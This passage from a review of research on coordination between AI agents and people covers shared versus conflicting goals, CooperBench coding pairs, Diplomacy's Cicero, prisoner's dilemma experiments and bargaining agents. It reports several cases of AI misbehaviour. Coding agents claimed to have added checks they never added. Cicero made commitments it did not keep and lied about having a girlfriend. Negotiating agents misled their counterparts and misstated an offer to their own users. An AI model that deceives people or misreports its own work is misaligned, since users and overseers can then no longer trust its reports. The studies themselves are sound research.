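Another reading is that the goals did not fully match. The researchers told participants to maximise the team's points, but people apparently also wanted to contribute a fair share of them. The Ignorant agent helped the team score but kept people from contributing that share. Experimenters who assign a common goal can't assume it is the only goal participants have.

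### Showing people what the agent thinks they want

An agent can also share its partner's goal while being unsure what that goal is. Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025), in *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, tested whether it helps to show people the agent's current guess. A participant walked a "worker" across a grid to one of several numbered stations. An AI "fetcher" had to work out which station the worker was heading for and bring the matching tool there. The pair tried to finish in as few steps as possible. Whenever the worker moved away from a station, the fetcher cut that station's probability to a twentieth of its value and rescaled the rest. It committed to a station once that station's probability passed 0.95. Until then, it moved in a direction that suited all the most likely stations, or waited.

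The 279 participants fell into three groups. One group could always see which stations the fetcher still considered possible, another could see this by pressing a button, and the third could not see it. All participants played each of four scenarios three times.

Seeing the fetcher's beliefs did not detectably change the number of steps or the time taken, and the three groups' averages were almost identical. It did not significantly change satisfaction or mental workload either.

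The paper's subtitle nevertheless says that sharing beliefs "boosts collaboration perception", a claim supported by participants' written answers. About half of those who always saw the fetcher's beliefs described deliberately trying to influence it, for instance by coaxing it toward the right toolbox. Among those who did not see its beliefs, 36 percent said its behaviour confused them. Amitai and colleagues used ChatGPT to find these themes, and one of the researchers checked the results. The answers suggest that people thought about the fetcher differently, but the satisfaction scores, which did not differ, are better evidence of whether they liked working with it more.

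Amitai and colleagues suspect that the extra information sometimes overloaded people at critical moments. A simpler explanation is that the fetcher's movements already revealed its beliefs. Most participants in every group noticed that it was responding to the direction they walked. The controller who cancelled the Miami reroute, by contrast, could not have worked out the reason for the reroute from the aircraft's track. Showing a partner's beliefs should help most when the partner's actions reveal little about them, which was not the case in this game.

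### How much disagreement the experiments covered

The mismatch in the search mission was mild compared with those in ordinary work. The robot and the student had the same two goals, a healthy soldier and a short mission, and differed only in how they weighed one against the other. With only two goals, a single number fully describes that difference, and the robot can learn it from a few dozen choices. Most students favored health, which made a good starting estimate easy to obtain. Bhat and Shi point out that their students were a fairly uniform group and that the preferences of a more varied population would be harder to estimate in advance.

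The learning method also assumed that the students' priorities would stay fixed. But a soldier with two minutes left might reasonably take risks that would have been foolish at the start. In *Effects of Learning State Dependence of Reward Weights on Trust*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2025) used an online study to learn how people's reward weights change with the situation, then compared a robot that used these changing weights with one that used constant weights. The robot with changing weights achieved better trust and team performance, but only in simulation and with risk levels that the researchers had chosen to bring out a difference.

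The robot could only give advice, so a student who disagreed with it lost nothing by ignoring it. If the robot had decided whether to send the vehicle, it would have imposed its priorities on the soldier, and a mismatch could have affected the performance score as well as trust. AI agents that act on a user's behalf are closer to that case.

None of the robots had a hidden or hostile aim either. The adaptive learner did adopt its estimate of the student's priorities, but the students could judge it only by its advice. If a robot had a different goal but had learned that matching people's thresholds made them follow it, it would have given the same advice at all 40 sites and should have earned the same trust.

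## Tests in which the partners are given a common goal

An experimenter can remove disagreement over goals from a task by scoring the partners together, so that neither succeeds unless both do. If they still fail, something else must be the cause, such as missing common ground or partners who can't do the work. Most recent tests of this kind pair language-model agents with each other, and a few pair an AI with people. Like the cockpit studies, these tests can show whether a common goal is enough for success, but not how much it contributes.

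### Private conventions in Overcooked and Hanabi

In 2019, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, adapted the video game Overcooked to test how well trained agents cooperate with people. Two cooks in a small kitchen carry onions to a pot and deliver the soup, and both receive the same reward for each delivery. Agents trained by self-play, or with copies of themselves, scored well with those copies but much worse with human partners.

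The agents had learned conventions that only their training partners shared. Suppose the cooks have to circle a counter in the middle of the kitchen. One pair of agents may learn to go clockwise and another anticlockwise. Both pairs earn a high reward, so neither has a reason to switch, but a cook from one pair will keep blocking a cook from the other. A person who joins either pair has to discover its convention by getting in the way.

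Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a few hints. Agents trained by self-play may use a hint that a card is red to mean "play your newest card". A copy of the agent follows this code, but a person takes the hint literally and plays the wrong card. The person and the agent are playing for the same score but have no common ground about what the hint means.

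Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Collaboration Tax* that these games would be difficult even for a player who had all the information, so a low score may come from poor play as well as poor coordination. An agent built on a language model can explain itself to a new partner in English, so it doesn't need a private code. Researchers have mostly used newer tests to find out whether being able to talk is enough for partners to coordinate well.

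### Two coding agents and one program

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks based on 12 open-source software libraries. Each agent gets a description of one feature to add to a program and can't see its partner's description. The two work on separate copies of the code and can message each other at any time. Software then merges their changes, and the pair succeeds only if the merged program passes the tests for both features.

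The features are compatible, because Khatua and colleagues wrote, for each group of features, one solution that contains them all. But the features usually involve the same parts of the code, and in 77 percent of tasks the reference solutions for the two features conflict. The agents formally have compatible goals and a joint score, but each is responsible for getting its own feature into the merged program and learns about the other feature only from its partner.

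In the original results, from January 2026, pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on 25 percent of tasks. That was about half the rate of a single agent that built both features.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their actions on messages, which reduced merge conflicts but didn't significantly raise the success rate. Pairs that opened with a plan had conflicts in 29 percent of tasks, compared with 52 percent for other pairs. Khatua and colleagues explain that the agents were fairly good at agreeing on who would edit which lines, but often failed to discuss what the code on those lines should do. In one case, two agents successfully divided up the lines but failed the task because they had never discussed which parameter values to use.

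Khatua and colleagues read 50 failures to find their causes. In 42 percent, one agent had clearly said what it was doing and the other acted as though it hadn't. This differs from the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown, in which the partner never receives the information. In an example quoted in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), one agent warned its partner that adding a certain section to the partner's copy of the code would make their two versions conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, and then added it.

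In another 32 percent, an agent didn't do what it had promised. One said it would add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported this as done, but the merged program didn't contain the check. The partner had relied on the promise and couldn't see the other copy. The remaining 26 percent were failures to communicate, such as leaving a direct question unanswered. These shares are rough, since two people could easily read the 50 transcripts differently. Still, broken promises were common enough to confirm that a language model's stated commitment is weak evidence of what it will do.

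In the version of the study presented in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues separated coordination from coding ability more directly by looking at tasks in which each agent could build its own feature when working alone. The best models still failed about half of these as pairs. Under the same constraints, the agents solved three out of ten tasks and pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten, so the tasks can be done when the work is split, at least by people.

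### How newer models score

Later models do better. In May 2026, the project's site, CooperBench (2026), published results for GPT-5.5 in several arrangements. In September, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relic*, recalculated those results after an audit of the tasks and added results for Claude Opus 4.6. The audit excluded 183 of the 652 tasks because the hidden tests required something that the instructions omitted, left unclear or contradicted. In one task, a parameter was named "compress" in the instructions but "compression" in the tests.

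| Arrangement | GPT-5.5, all 652 tasks | GPT-5.5, 469 tasks left after the audit | Claude Opus 4.6, 47 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent builds both features | 55.5% | 66.3% | 26 solved |
| Two equal partners | 50.5% | 59.1% | 13 solved |
| A lead and a member with shared notes | 61.8% | 74.4% | not tested |
| Two equal partners with enforced rules | not tested | not tested | 28 solved |

Two GPT-5.5 agents working as equals now score within five to seven percentage points of a single agent. This result isn't directly comparable with the January results, because the GPT-5.5 pairs could also exchange code through Git, a version-control program. Pairs of Claude Opus 4.6 agents still solved half as many tasks as one agent. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so these figures don't cover the best agents at the end of 2026.

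Given the audit, the developers in the human pairs probably worked on a cleaner selection of tasks, since a success rate of 90 percent would be hard to reach if more than a quarter of the tasks had flawed tests.

Sharing code caused a new kind of failure. In 32 percent of the GPT-5.5 pairs, the agents copied each other's changes until both had the same code, which contained a solution for one feature but not the other.

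The lead-and-member team, which shared a task list and a scratchpad for notes, did better than a single agent using the same model for the same job. In a test on 50 tasks, the full team solved 31. Without the task list it solved 20 of the 48 that finished, and without the scratchpad 15 of 46. Dropping a formal protocol, under which the lead spent time chasing its partner to mark items as done, raised the score to 35. Written common ground seems to have helped a lot, unlike formal rules for communication.

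But the lead also assembled the final program by itself, so the team avoided some coordination instead of getting better at it. The assembly took about two minutes after the member had finished, and two equal partners don't spend that time on coordination. CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) found the same advantage in working one after the other. On 14 tasks with closely linked features, agents that worked in sequence and handed over a written agreement solved eight, a single agent solved five, and agents that worked in parallel solved two.

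Du and colleagues kept the partners equal and gave them a way to make rules. When agents keep running into the same problem, they can propose a rule, such as requiring a review and up-to-date test results before anyone changes code that others depend on. The software enforces approved rules. In the 47-task comparison, two agents with this system solved more than twice as many tasks as two agents without it, matching a single agent.

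In a separate experiment, Du and colleagues passed rules on to new agents that had not helped write them. The new agents' programs passed 25 percent of test cases with no rules, 35 percent with the rules as text, and 41 percent when software also enforced them. Klein and colleagues proposed external enforcement mainly to limit machines, but this result shows that it can also support coordination when the useful steps are regular enough to write down.

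This system's headline result, 79.1 percent on the 469 audited tasks, is less reliable because Du and colleagues audited the tasks while their own system was running. The system had failed 123 of the tasks they excluded and passed only 21. Before exclusions, it scored 63.0 percent on the 616 tasks with a result, about the same as the GPT-5.5 team with a lead.

Better models don't always coordinate better. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (November 2026), agents had a shared store but were not told to coordinate through it. GPT-6 Astra agents coordinated in all 50 runs, but so did agents using the older GPT-5.4, and those using OpenAI's smallest model did so in 45 of 49. Agents using one of Google's larger models never coordinated. In the main study, most of the variation came from whether agents wrote anything in the store, since they generally read what was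 there.

### Puzzles that one agent could solve alone

Sun and colleagues chose 32 puzzles that a single model can usually solve when it has all the information. They then divided the information between two copies of the same model, which had to talk to find the answer. The "collaboration tax" is the difference in average score:

tax = (score of one agent with all the information) − (score of two agents with part of it each).

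Sun and colleagues compared how eleven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored alone and in pairs. A model that scored 0.9 alone and 0.6 in a pair would lose 0.3, or a third of its solo score. The weakest models lost roughly half of their solo score, and the strongest lost less. Every model lost the most on spatial puzzles, such as finding a route, where one misunderstood step spoils the rest.

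In the failed conversations, agents stated facts that neither had been given, didn't ask for facts they needed, didn't combine the two halves before answering, or accepted the partner's answer without checking it. Of these habits, failing to combine the two halves best predicted a large loss. Instructions aimed at all four habits recovered a substantial part of the loss. A few extra sentences in the prompt would probably not have helped so much if the models had lacked the reasoning ability.

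Pairs should be expected to do somewhat worse than a single agent with all the information, though. That agent could in principle work through both sides of any conversation the pair might have, so an ideal agent would never do worse alone. Combining two partial views is also extra work, even for someone who has both.

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) included a control for that extra work. They tested 32 models on small mazes, giving each of two partners a map with about half the squares hidden. They also gave both incomplete maps to a single agent. About a third of the models did significantly worse with two incomplete maps than with a full one. Nearly all of them did worse again when they worked with a copy of themselves. The second drop is good evidence of a coordination problem, because the single agent had the same two incomplete maps and only the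 partner was new.

In one of their transcripts, such a problem started when two copies of the model Grok 3 used different coordinate orders for their maps. One wrote the row first, and the other took the first number to be the column. The start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same in either order, so nothing alerted the agents to the mismatch. When their maps seemed to disagree about a square, the first agent decided that its own map must be wrong and apologised. It had also reported a hidden square as a clear path, so the transcript shows a lack of skill as well as a lack of common ground.

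Davidson and colleagues found that a stronger model could prevent much of the loss by taking the first few turns and then handing over to a weaker one. This fits the finding that coding agents had fewer conflicts when they began with a plan. Klein and colleagues had also observed that good human teams build common ground early.

Hernandez and Wilson (2026), in *PARLEY*, adapted four tasks from psychology for pairs of agents running GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The pairs succeeded in 60.5 percent of 400 conversations:

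- 80 percent when each agent saw a slightly different picture and they had to find the differences;
- 73 percent when they filled in a grid together, one placing crosses and the other circles;
- 55 percent when one agent directed the other across a map that only the first could see;
- 34 percent when one described abstract figures for the other to pick out and put in order.

Hernandez and Wilson sorted the failures into six types. Two are failures of coordination, in which agents did not verify that something was right or did not establish what a message meant. Two others are errors in seeing and spatial reasoning, which a model could make without a partner. The last two are losing track of progress and ignoring feedback. Agents that ignored feedback often kept repeating a failed approach. These agents erred by going along with their partner too readily, whereas people tend to err by assuming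 that others see what they see. Adding an instruction for each type of failure raised the success rate to 70.5 percent.

PARLEY has no test in which one agent has all the information, so it can't show how much of the failure came from having a partner. GPT-4o's low score for describing abstract figures may reflect trouble interpreting images as much as trouble building common ground.

### Coordination in an open-ended world

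In these puzzles, the agents knew what they had to coordinate. Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, put teams in a survival game called ALEM, where they explore, make tools, trade and fight. Some jobs require two or more agents to act at the same moment, and others require one to start and another to finish within a short time. The agents have to notice these jobs themselves and decide who will do what.

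Tessera and colleagues tested thirteen models, which averaged about 6 percent of the available reward on the hardest setting. They scored ordinary achievements separately from those that need coordination. Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 13.8 percent of the ordinary reward and 17.5 percent of the coordination reward. GPT-5.4 earned nearly as much of the ordinary reward, 11.8 percent, but only 4.2 percent of the coordination reward. Its agents revived fallen teammates about half as often as Gemini's did, although they traded with each other more.

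Communication contributed more to coordination than memory or reasoning did. Knowing the rules also mattered. Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, earned 0.7 percent of the coordination reward when it knew only the rules of the underlying game, and 8.8 percent when it also received the rules for coordination and reminders during play. Some of what looks like poor teamwork may therefore come from not knowing what the situation requires.

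ALEM measures the team's success, but by default it rewards a joint achievement only for the agents that took part. The agents' goals are therefore somewhere between common and compatible. Three of the researchers played a single two-hour session on the hardest setting and earned 22.1 percent of the total reward, compared with 15.4 percent for the Gemini team. The researchers had designed the game, so their score is a poor guide to how ordinary people would do.

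### What pairs of agents can tell us about people working with AI

Khatua and colleagues suppose that agents need the same abilities to coordinate with people as with each other. There is some support for this. An agent that ignores its partner's message or reports unfinished work as done would cause the same trouble for a human colleague. In *SWE-Touch*, a test in which users edit the code while an agent is working on it, current models were largely unable to notice the edits and adapt to them.

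In other ways, two agents are a poor substitute for a person and an agent. The two agents may share a weakness, so neither catches the other's mistake. A person can follow up on an unanswered question or open the file to see whether the promised check is there. Human partners could therefore raise the success rate, but they would do so by taking on more of the coordination, as Klein and colleagues predicted.

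Agents that succeed with each other may not succeed with people. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, cite a 2016 study by Corti and Gillespie in which people were less likely to repair a misunderstanding when they believed their partner was an AI. Copies of a model also share a vocabulary and habits that a person may not, which was the problem with self-play in Overcooked.

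### People with an AI partner

Poelitz and colleagues designed a puzzle that a person and an AI have to solve by talking and acting together, and varied how well the partners could follow the state of the task. They tested it online with GPT-4.1. The results reproduced established findings about how people build common ground, but also showed clear differences when the partner was an AI.

Poelitz and colleagues' benchmark looks at whether the partners' actions fit together as well as at their conversation, because conversation alone can be a misleading sign of common ground. When two people repeatedly describe the same odd shapes to each other, they settle on names and need fewer words. A language model can also repeat its partner's terms, but it may do so because it tends to reuse words already in the conversation. It is harder to make actions fit together by repeating words.

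Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025), in *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, tested the effect of merely believing that a teammate is an AI. Teams of three steered a virtual spacecraft through rings, with each member controlling one kind of movement and seeing part of the view. In ten teams, all three members were ordinary participants. In twelve others, the third member was "Alice", a human expert whom the researchers introduced as an advanced AI.

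The teams with Alice passed through significantly fewer rings than the all-human teams. The difference was not significant when the rings were large, but it became significant as they got smaller. Alice's teammates made more control movements and talked less than people in the all-human teams.

Neither the goal nor the machine's abilities can explain the result, but the label "AI" may not be the only cause, because the teams differed in other ways too. The third member of each human team was a beginner who learned the task along with the others, while Alice was an expert who had practised behaving consistently. The researchers also ran all the human teams first. The gap was not significant in the first session but was in the second and third, which might mean that three beginners learned to adapt to one another in a way that Alice did not.

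Less talking can't fully explain the gap either, because it was just as clear in trials where nobody was allowed to speak. To isolate the effect of the label, the researchers would need to put the same expert on every team and have a random half of the teams believe the expert was an AI.

Participants came to see Alice as more helpful and trustworthy over time, yet their teams continued to do worse. Impressions of a partner therefore need to be measured separately from the score. Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) developed two questionnaires for this purpose in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* and tried them in three studies with 409 people. The tasks were a cooperative card game, work with a language model and work with a decision-support system.

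Their Perceived Cooperativity Scale comes directly from joint activity theory. It covers eight qualities of a good partner, such as making its state and intentions visible, knowing its own limits and responding to direction. The Teaming Perception Scale covers the sense of being a team, including the person's own contribution and how much each side supported the other. Both have a version for human partners, so researchers can compare a person's impressions of an AI with impressions of a colleague.

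Both scales distinguished between more and less cooperative partners, so they are useful for finding out whether people notice good coordination. But a high rating doesn't establish that the coordination was good. A coding agent that confidently reported a missing check as finished might score well for keeping its partner informed until someone merged the code and discovered the problem.

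## Experiments in which the partners' goals conflict

The coding agents in CooperBench often broke their promises, but neither could raise its score by doing so, because the pair succeeded or failed together. When partners' goals conflict, one of them may gain by breaking a promise. To study what keeps such partners cooperating, researchers use games in which they set how much each outcome is worth to each player.

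### Coordination problems and cooperation problems

In a coordination problem, everyone gains by matching actions, so nobody has a reason to leave an arrangement once it is working. The cooks in Overcooked who block each other at the counter have this kind of problem. In a cooperation problem, each party could do better by defecting, or breaking the arrangement while the other keeps to it. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) illustrates both with traffic. Drivers have to settle on a side of the road, but a driver who wants to overtake can gain by briefly leaving it.

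Talking alone can solve a coordination problem, but in a cooperation problem the parties also need a reason to do what they said they would. A shared goal would give them one. Gal and Grosz (2022) write in *Multi-Agent Systems* that AI models of collaboration include a shared overarching goal in the definition of collaboration, and that much recent research concerns machines that have to coordinate with people without such a goal.

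### What replaces a common goal in a repeated game

The standard example of a cooperation problem is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time, and each wants as many points as possible:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 points each | 0 for you, 5 for your partner |
| **You defect** | 5 for you, 0 for your partner | 1 point each |

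In a single round, you do better by defecting whatever your partner does. You get 5 points instead of 3 if your partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if your partner defects. Two players who both reason this way get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Now suppose that after every round there is a chance δ of another one, and that a single defection ends cooperation for good. A player who keeps cooperating can expect 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

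3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ 0.5.

If the partner takes one extra round to notice, the defector collects 5 points twice. The defector's total becomes 5 + 5δ + δ²/(1 − δ), and cooperating earns at least as much only when δ² ≥ 0.5, or δ ≥ 0.71. With a 60 percent chance of another round, steady cooperation is worth 7.5 points, compared with 6.5 for a defection noticed at once and 8.9 for one noticed a round later. If the defector can collect 5 points for ten rounds, the threshold rises to 0.93.

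All this would be unnecessary if both players cared only about their combined points. Cooperating would then be better in every round, because it would raise the total from 5 to 6 if the other player cooperated and from 2 to 5 if the other defected. Partial agreement helps too. If each player values the other's points at a fifth of their own, mutual cooperation is worth 3.6, defecting alone is still worth 5 and mutual defection is worth 1.2, so the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.37. With one round's delay, the threshold is 0.61.

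Being able to see what a partner does and expecting to meet again therefore partly replace a common goal. Joint activity researchers value observability because it lets people predict and redirect a machine. When goals conflict, observability also removes the gain from cheating.

Cooperation can last when these thresholds are met, but for it to start, each player also needs some reason to expect the other to cooperate. Two players who each expect the other to defect will both defect, however likely another round is.

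### A learning machine and cheap talk

In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) looked for an algorithm that could build a cooperative relationship with people in many games. They compared 25 existing algorithms, and one called S++ did best overall. S++ chooses among a set of ready-made strategies. It keeps an aspiration level, which is its estimate of the average payoff it can achieve, and ignores strategies that can't reach that level. After following one of the remaining strategies for several rounds, it moves the aspiration level toward what it earned.

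S++ cooperated well with copies of itself, but when it played with people, they cooperated in fewer than 30 percent of rounds. Crandall and colleagues then created S#, a version of S++ that could choose from a set of messages to send before each round and take its partner's messages into account when choosing a strategy. Economists call such messages "cheap talk" because they don't directly affect the payoffs and aren't binding.

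In the last of their studies, 66 people played three games, including the prisoner's dilemma, without knowing whether their partner was a person or S#. Cheap talk doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between people and between people and S#. It didn't change the games' payoffs, but it helped partners settle into cooperation sooner. This worked even though S# sent more threats and hateful messages than people did, and less praise.

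Two copies of S# cooperated more reliably than two people. S# rarely stopped cooperating once cooperation was established, and its actions usually matched its messages because the messages described the strategy it was following. Many people defected after cooperation had begun and nearly always lost points by doing so, and a sizeable share broke promises. Crandall and colleagues estimate that if people had behaved like S# in these two respects, pairs of people would have done almost as well as pairs of S#.

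S# was loyal without sharing its partner's goal, but its loyalty depended on the partner. In the game Chicken, S++ first tried to bully a copy of itself and played fairly only when that failed. Against a simpler learning algorithm that yielded, it learned to keep bullying. The follow-up article *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* notes that S# often fails to establish cooperation with people when it can't talk to them.

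### Cicero and its allies

The board game Diplomacy offers more opportunities for betrayal. Seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe just before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then all reveal their moves at once. Players need allies to get far, but only one can win outright.

In 2022, Meta researchers entered an AI system called Cicero in an online Diplomacy league without telling the other players which games it was in. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that Cicero averaged 25.8 percent of the points across 40 games, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4 percent. It ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who played more than one game.

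Cicero combines a language model with a planner. The planner predicts what everyone will do and chooses Cicero's move, and the language model writes messages that fit the move. Bakhtin and colleagues say that this made Cicero "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. *AI Deception (2023)*, a survey of AI systems that mislead people, disputes this. It describes a commitment that Cicero never intended to keep, an attack on Russia that broke an agreement, and a lie that made Cicero seem to be a person with a girlfriend.

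Cicero's design is consistent with both descriptions. It based its messages on its planned move for the current turn, but it replanned after every message and played its latest plan, so a sincere promise could be out of date minutes later. Its statements about later turns came from a model of what human players tend to do, not from the planner. Cicero also held back messages that would hurt its own prospects, such as a warning to a player it was about to attack. In joint activity terms, it could withdraw from an alliance without signalling this to its partner, even if everything it had said was true at the time.

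In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured how often Cicero deceived people in 24 new games. The human players knew that at least one opponent was a machine, and they marked any message they sent or received that they thought was a lie. Software compared promises with moves and checked whether people changed their planned moves after a suggestion.

| | Cicero to people | People to Cicero | People to people |
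|---|---|---|---|
| Messages flagged as broken commitments | 0.76% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Messages the sender marked as lies | not applicable | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| Messages the receiver took for lies | 14.4% | not applicable | 7.1% |
| Suggestions that changed the other's move | 10.9% | 8.6% | 21.1% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues report lower rates than the table for the lies that senders marked, 3.7 percent to Cicero and 0.6 percent to other people, because they divide both counts by all the messages people sent. The table divides each count by the messages sent to that kind of partner, because people wrote to Cicero more than twice as often as to each other. By the table's rates, people lied to Cicero between two and three times as often as to each other, rather than six.

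Cicero apparently broke its commitments less often than people did, yet they trusted it less and took its suggestions about half as often as each other's. The finding about broken commitments is the weakest of these, because only about half of the broken commitments that the software flagged were real, and it could miss a vague promise of alliance.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but its victories are a poor measure of how well it cooperated. When seven copies of Cicero played one another, being able to talk gained a player at most about 0.2 of a territory, compared with 2.8 territories for playing France instead of a middling country.

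Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people lied to Cicero because they thought it wouldn't hold a grudge. They had some reason to think so, because Cicero evaluated messages only for the current turn and did not model how they would affect a relationship over the rest of the game. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the prospect of a lasting grudge makes defection unprofitable.

General-purpose language models can now play Diplomacy with full negotiation. *Democratizing Diplomacy (2025)* tracked the promises that each of several models made over eight games. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the smallest share of its promises, and Kimi K2, a strong competitor, broke the largest. The share of broken promises had no clear relationship to model size. *Should I Trust You? (2025)* uses part of Cicero to identify proposals that are likely to be deceptive.

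### People and a language model in the prisoner's dilemma

In the 2018 study, players chose their cheap-talk messages from a list. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) let people chat freely with GPT-5.2 before playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their 234 participants earned 30 points for mutual cooperation, 37 for defecting alone, 17 for mutual defection and none for cooperating alone. After each round, the game had an 80 percent chance of continuing.

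With these payoffs, cooperation can last if the chance of another round is at least 0.35. Cooperating would still be worthwhile even if a defection went unnoticed for three extra rounds. Yet without chat, people cooperated in only 49 percent of rounds. One conversation at the start of each game raised this to 84 percent, and a conversation before every round raised it to 85 percent.

GPT-5.2 cooperated at the start of about nine games in ten or more, with or without chat, so this increase did not come from GPT-5.2 becoming more cooperative. But people who couldn't chat with it couldn't know in advance that it would cooperate. When cooperation broke down without chat, the person had defected first in 99.6 percent of cases, and GPT-5.2 then usually retaliated for the rest of the game. Taken together, people and GPT-5.2 kept at least 94 percent of their promises to cooperate if the other player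 did. When they could chat every round, they carried out only half of their threats to punish a defection.

When people chatted with another person before every round, they cooperated in 76 percent of rounds, somewhat less than with the AI. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that once people can talk, they cooperate with a machine at least as readily as with a person. This differs from earlier negotiation studies that Gal and Grosz describe, in which people trusted computers as much as they trusted other people but treated them less fairly.

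However, two differences between the groups weaken the comparison with a human partner. Pairs of people had 40 seconds to chat, while people talking to the AI had 120 seconds, to allow for delays in its replies. The two groups also came from different universities. The people who played the AI with chat and those who played it without chat came from different universities too, but that is unlikely to explain a jump as large as 35 percentage points. An earlier experiment with the same payoffs found an even larger effect of chat between people, although its players received less reliable information about each other's moves.

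It is less clear that GPT-5.2's goals conflicted with anyone's. The participants received money for their points, but points matter to a language model only if its training or instructions make it pursue them. Anwar and Georgalos cite studies in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 hardly responded to changes in the chance of another round, although in theory this should matter a great deal. If GPT-5.2 is similar, it cooperates because of a disposition it acquired in training, not to preserve a valuable relationship. It could then continue to cooperate when nobody is watching, but the thresholds can't be used to predict when it would stop.

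### Agents that bargain for someone else

Many AI agents will face conflicting goals while representing a user. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied this in 11,200 simulated negotiations with eight models. In some, an agent received its user's preferences in writing and bargained alone. In others, it could consult the user while negotiating, and the user had to approve the deal. Another language model played the user.

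Agents with a user present got 13.7 percent more for that user on average. The gain was 36 percent in haggling over the price of one item and 26 percent in splitting $100, where anything one side wins comes from the other. It did not change significantly in two games where the players divided several kinds of goods that they valued differently, so that both could gain from a trade. The agents bargained harder for their users but did not cooperate better with the other side.

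With a user present, agents also misled the other side about twice as often, for example by threatening to turn to buyers who didn't exist. In 14.3 percent of games they mistreated their own users. One agent told its user that the other side had offered $52 when the real offer was $48. These lapses were not associated with better or worse payouts, so a user couldn't detect them by looking at the deal. They also persisted when the user sent only neutral messages such as "I'll leave it to you", although the extra money disappeared. An agent can therefore share its user's goal of a better deal and still be an unreliable partner.

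In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave some bargaining agents information about the other side's preferences. The agents represented these preferences accurately in their reasoning but did not reliably get better deals. The opening offers largely determined the final agreements. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) summarises a comparison in which groups of people and groups of language models gained about the same amount in total. The language models made cautious offers that others usually accepted, while people demanded more and were refused more often.

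Anthropic's *Project Deal* tested bargaining between AI agents over real goods. For a week, Claude models bought and sold on behalf of employees in the company's San Francisco office, and no person approved the deals along the way. In two of the four parallel runs, Anthropic mixed a stronger and a weaker model to see whether the stronger one would have an advantage. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*, the model's capability affected the outcome. Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46 percent said they would pay for such a service.

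### Delegating to a person and to an AI

Economists have long studied conflict between someone who delegates work, called the principal, and the agent who does it. If the principal can't see how hard the agent works, the agent may cut corners, a problem known as moral hazard. The usual remedy is a contract that pays for results. Suppose a careful worker succeeds 90 percent of the time and a careless one 60 percent, and taking care costs the worker $3. Care raises the chance of earning a bonus for success by 30 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if the bonus is at least $10. The bonus gives the worker a reason to do the project well, even though the worker still doesn't care about it for its own sake.

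Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen propose similar contracts for AI, and discuss how delegating to an AI agent differs from delegating to a person. Employers know that people respond to money, while an AI agent's response depends on its training. When instructions are unclear, a person can fall back on common sense and social standards, which an AI agent doesn't inherently have. But developers can program or train what an AI agent tries to maximise, which no employer can do with a worker. The company that provides the AI also has its own interests, which may differ from the user's.

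Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen argue for contracts largely because the company running an AI service has its own interests. A user may send the service a sensitive task without knowing whether a strong model or a cheap one will handle it. In an experiment they describe, an algorithm calculated payments that would give the service a financial reason to choose the strongest of three models. The user paid $0.03 automatically for each long answer, had short answers checked at some cost, and paid $0.47 for each good short one. The user did 14 percent better than under the best simpler scheme. The experiment used models from 2024 or earlier and calculated what a profit-seeking service would choose instead of observing a real one.

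Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen go further and treat the AI agent itself as if it wanted money. Their main evidence is that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did worse on complex engineering tasks after Anthropic changed how it decides how much effort to use. Because Anthropic made the changes, they are better evidence about providers' incentives than about the agent's own goals. A contract can give the provider a reason to supply a careful agent, but it gives the agent a reason to be careful only if the provider has trained it to respond to payment.

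### How the games differ from work

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players know what every outcome is worth and what counts as defecting. At work, people often find out what they want as they go, and two colleagues may honestly disagree about whether one has let the other down. Someone who stops cooperating for good after one apparent defection would sometimes be punishing a misunderstanding. Anwar and Georgalos calculate that, with their payoffs, cooperating is the better bet for a player who thinks there is at least a 27 percent chance that the partner will cooperate until betrayed rather than always defect. If one signal in ten about a player's move is wrong, the threshold rises to 40 percent.

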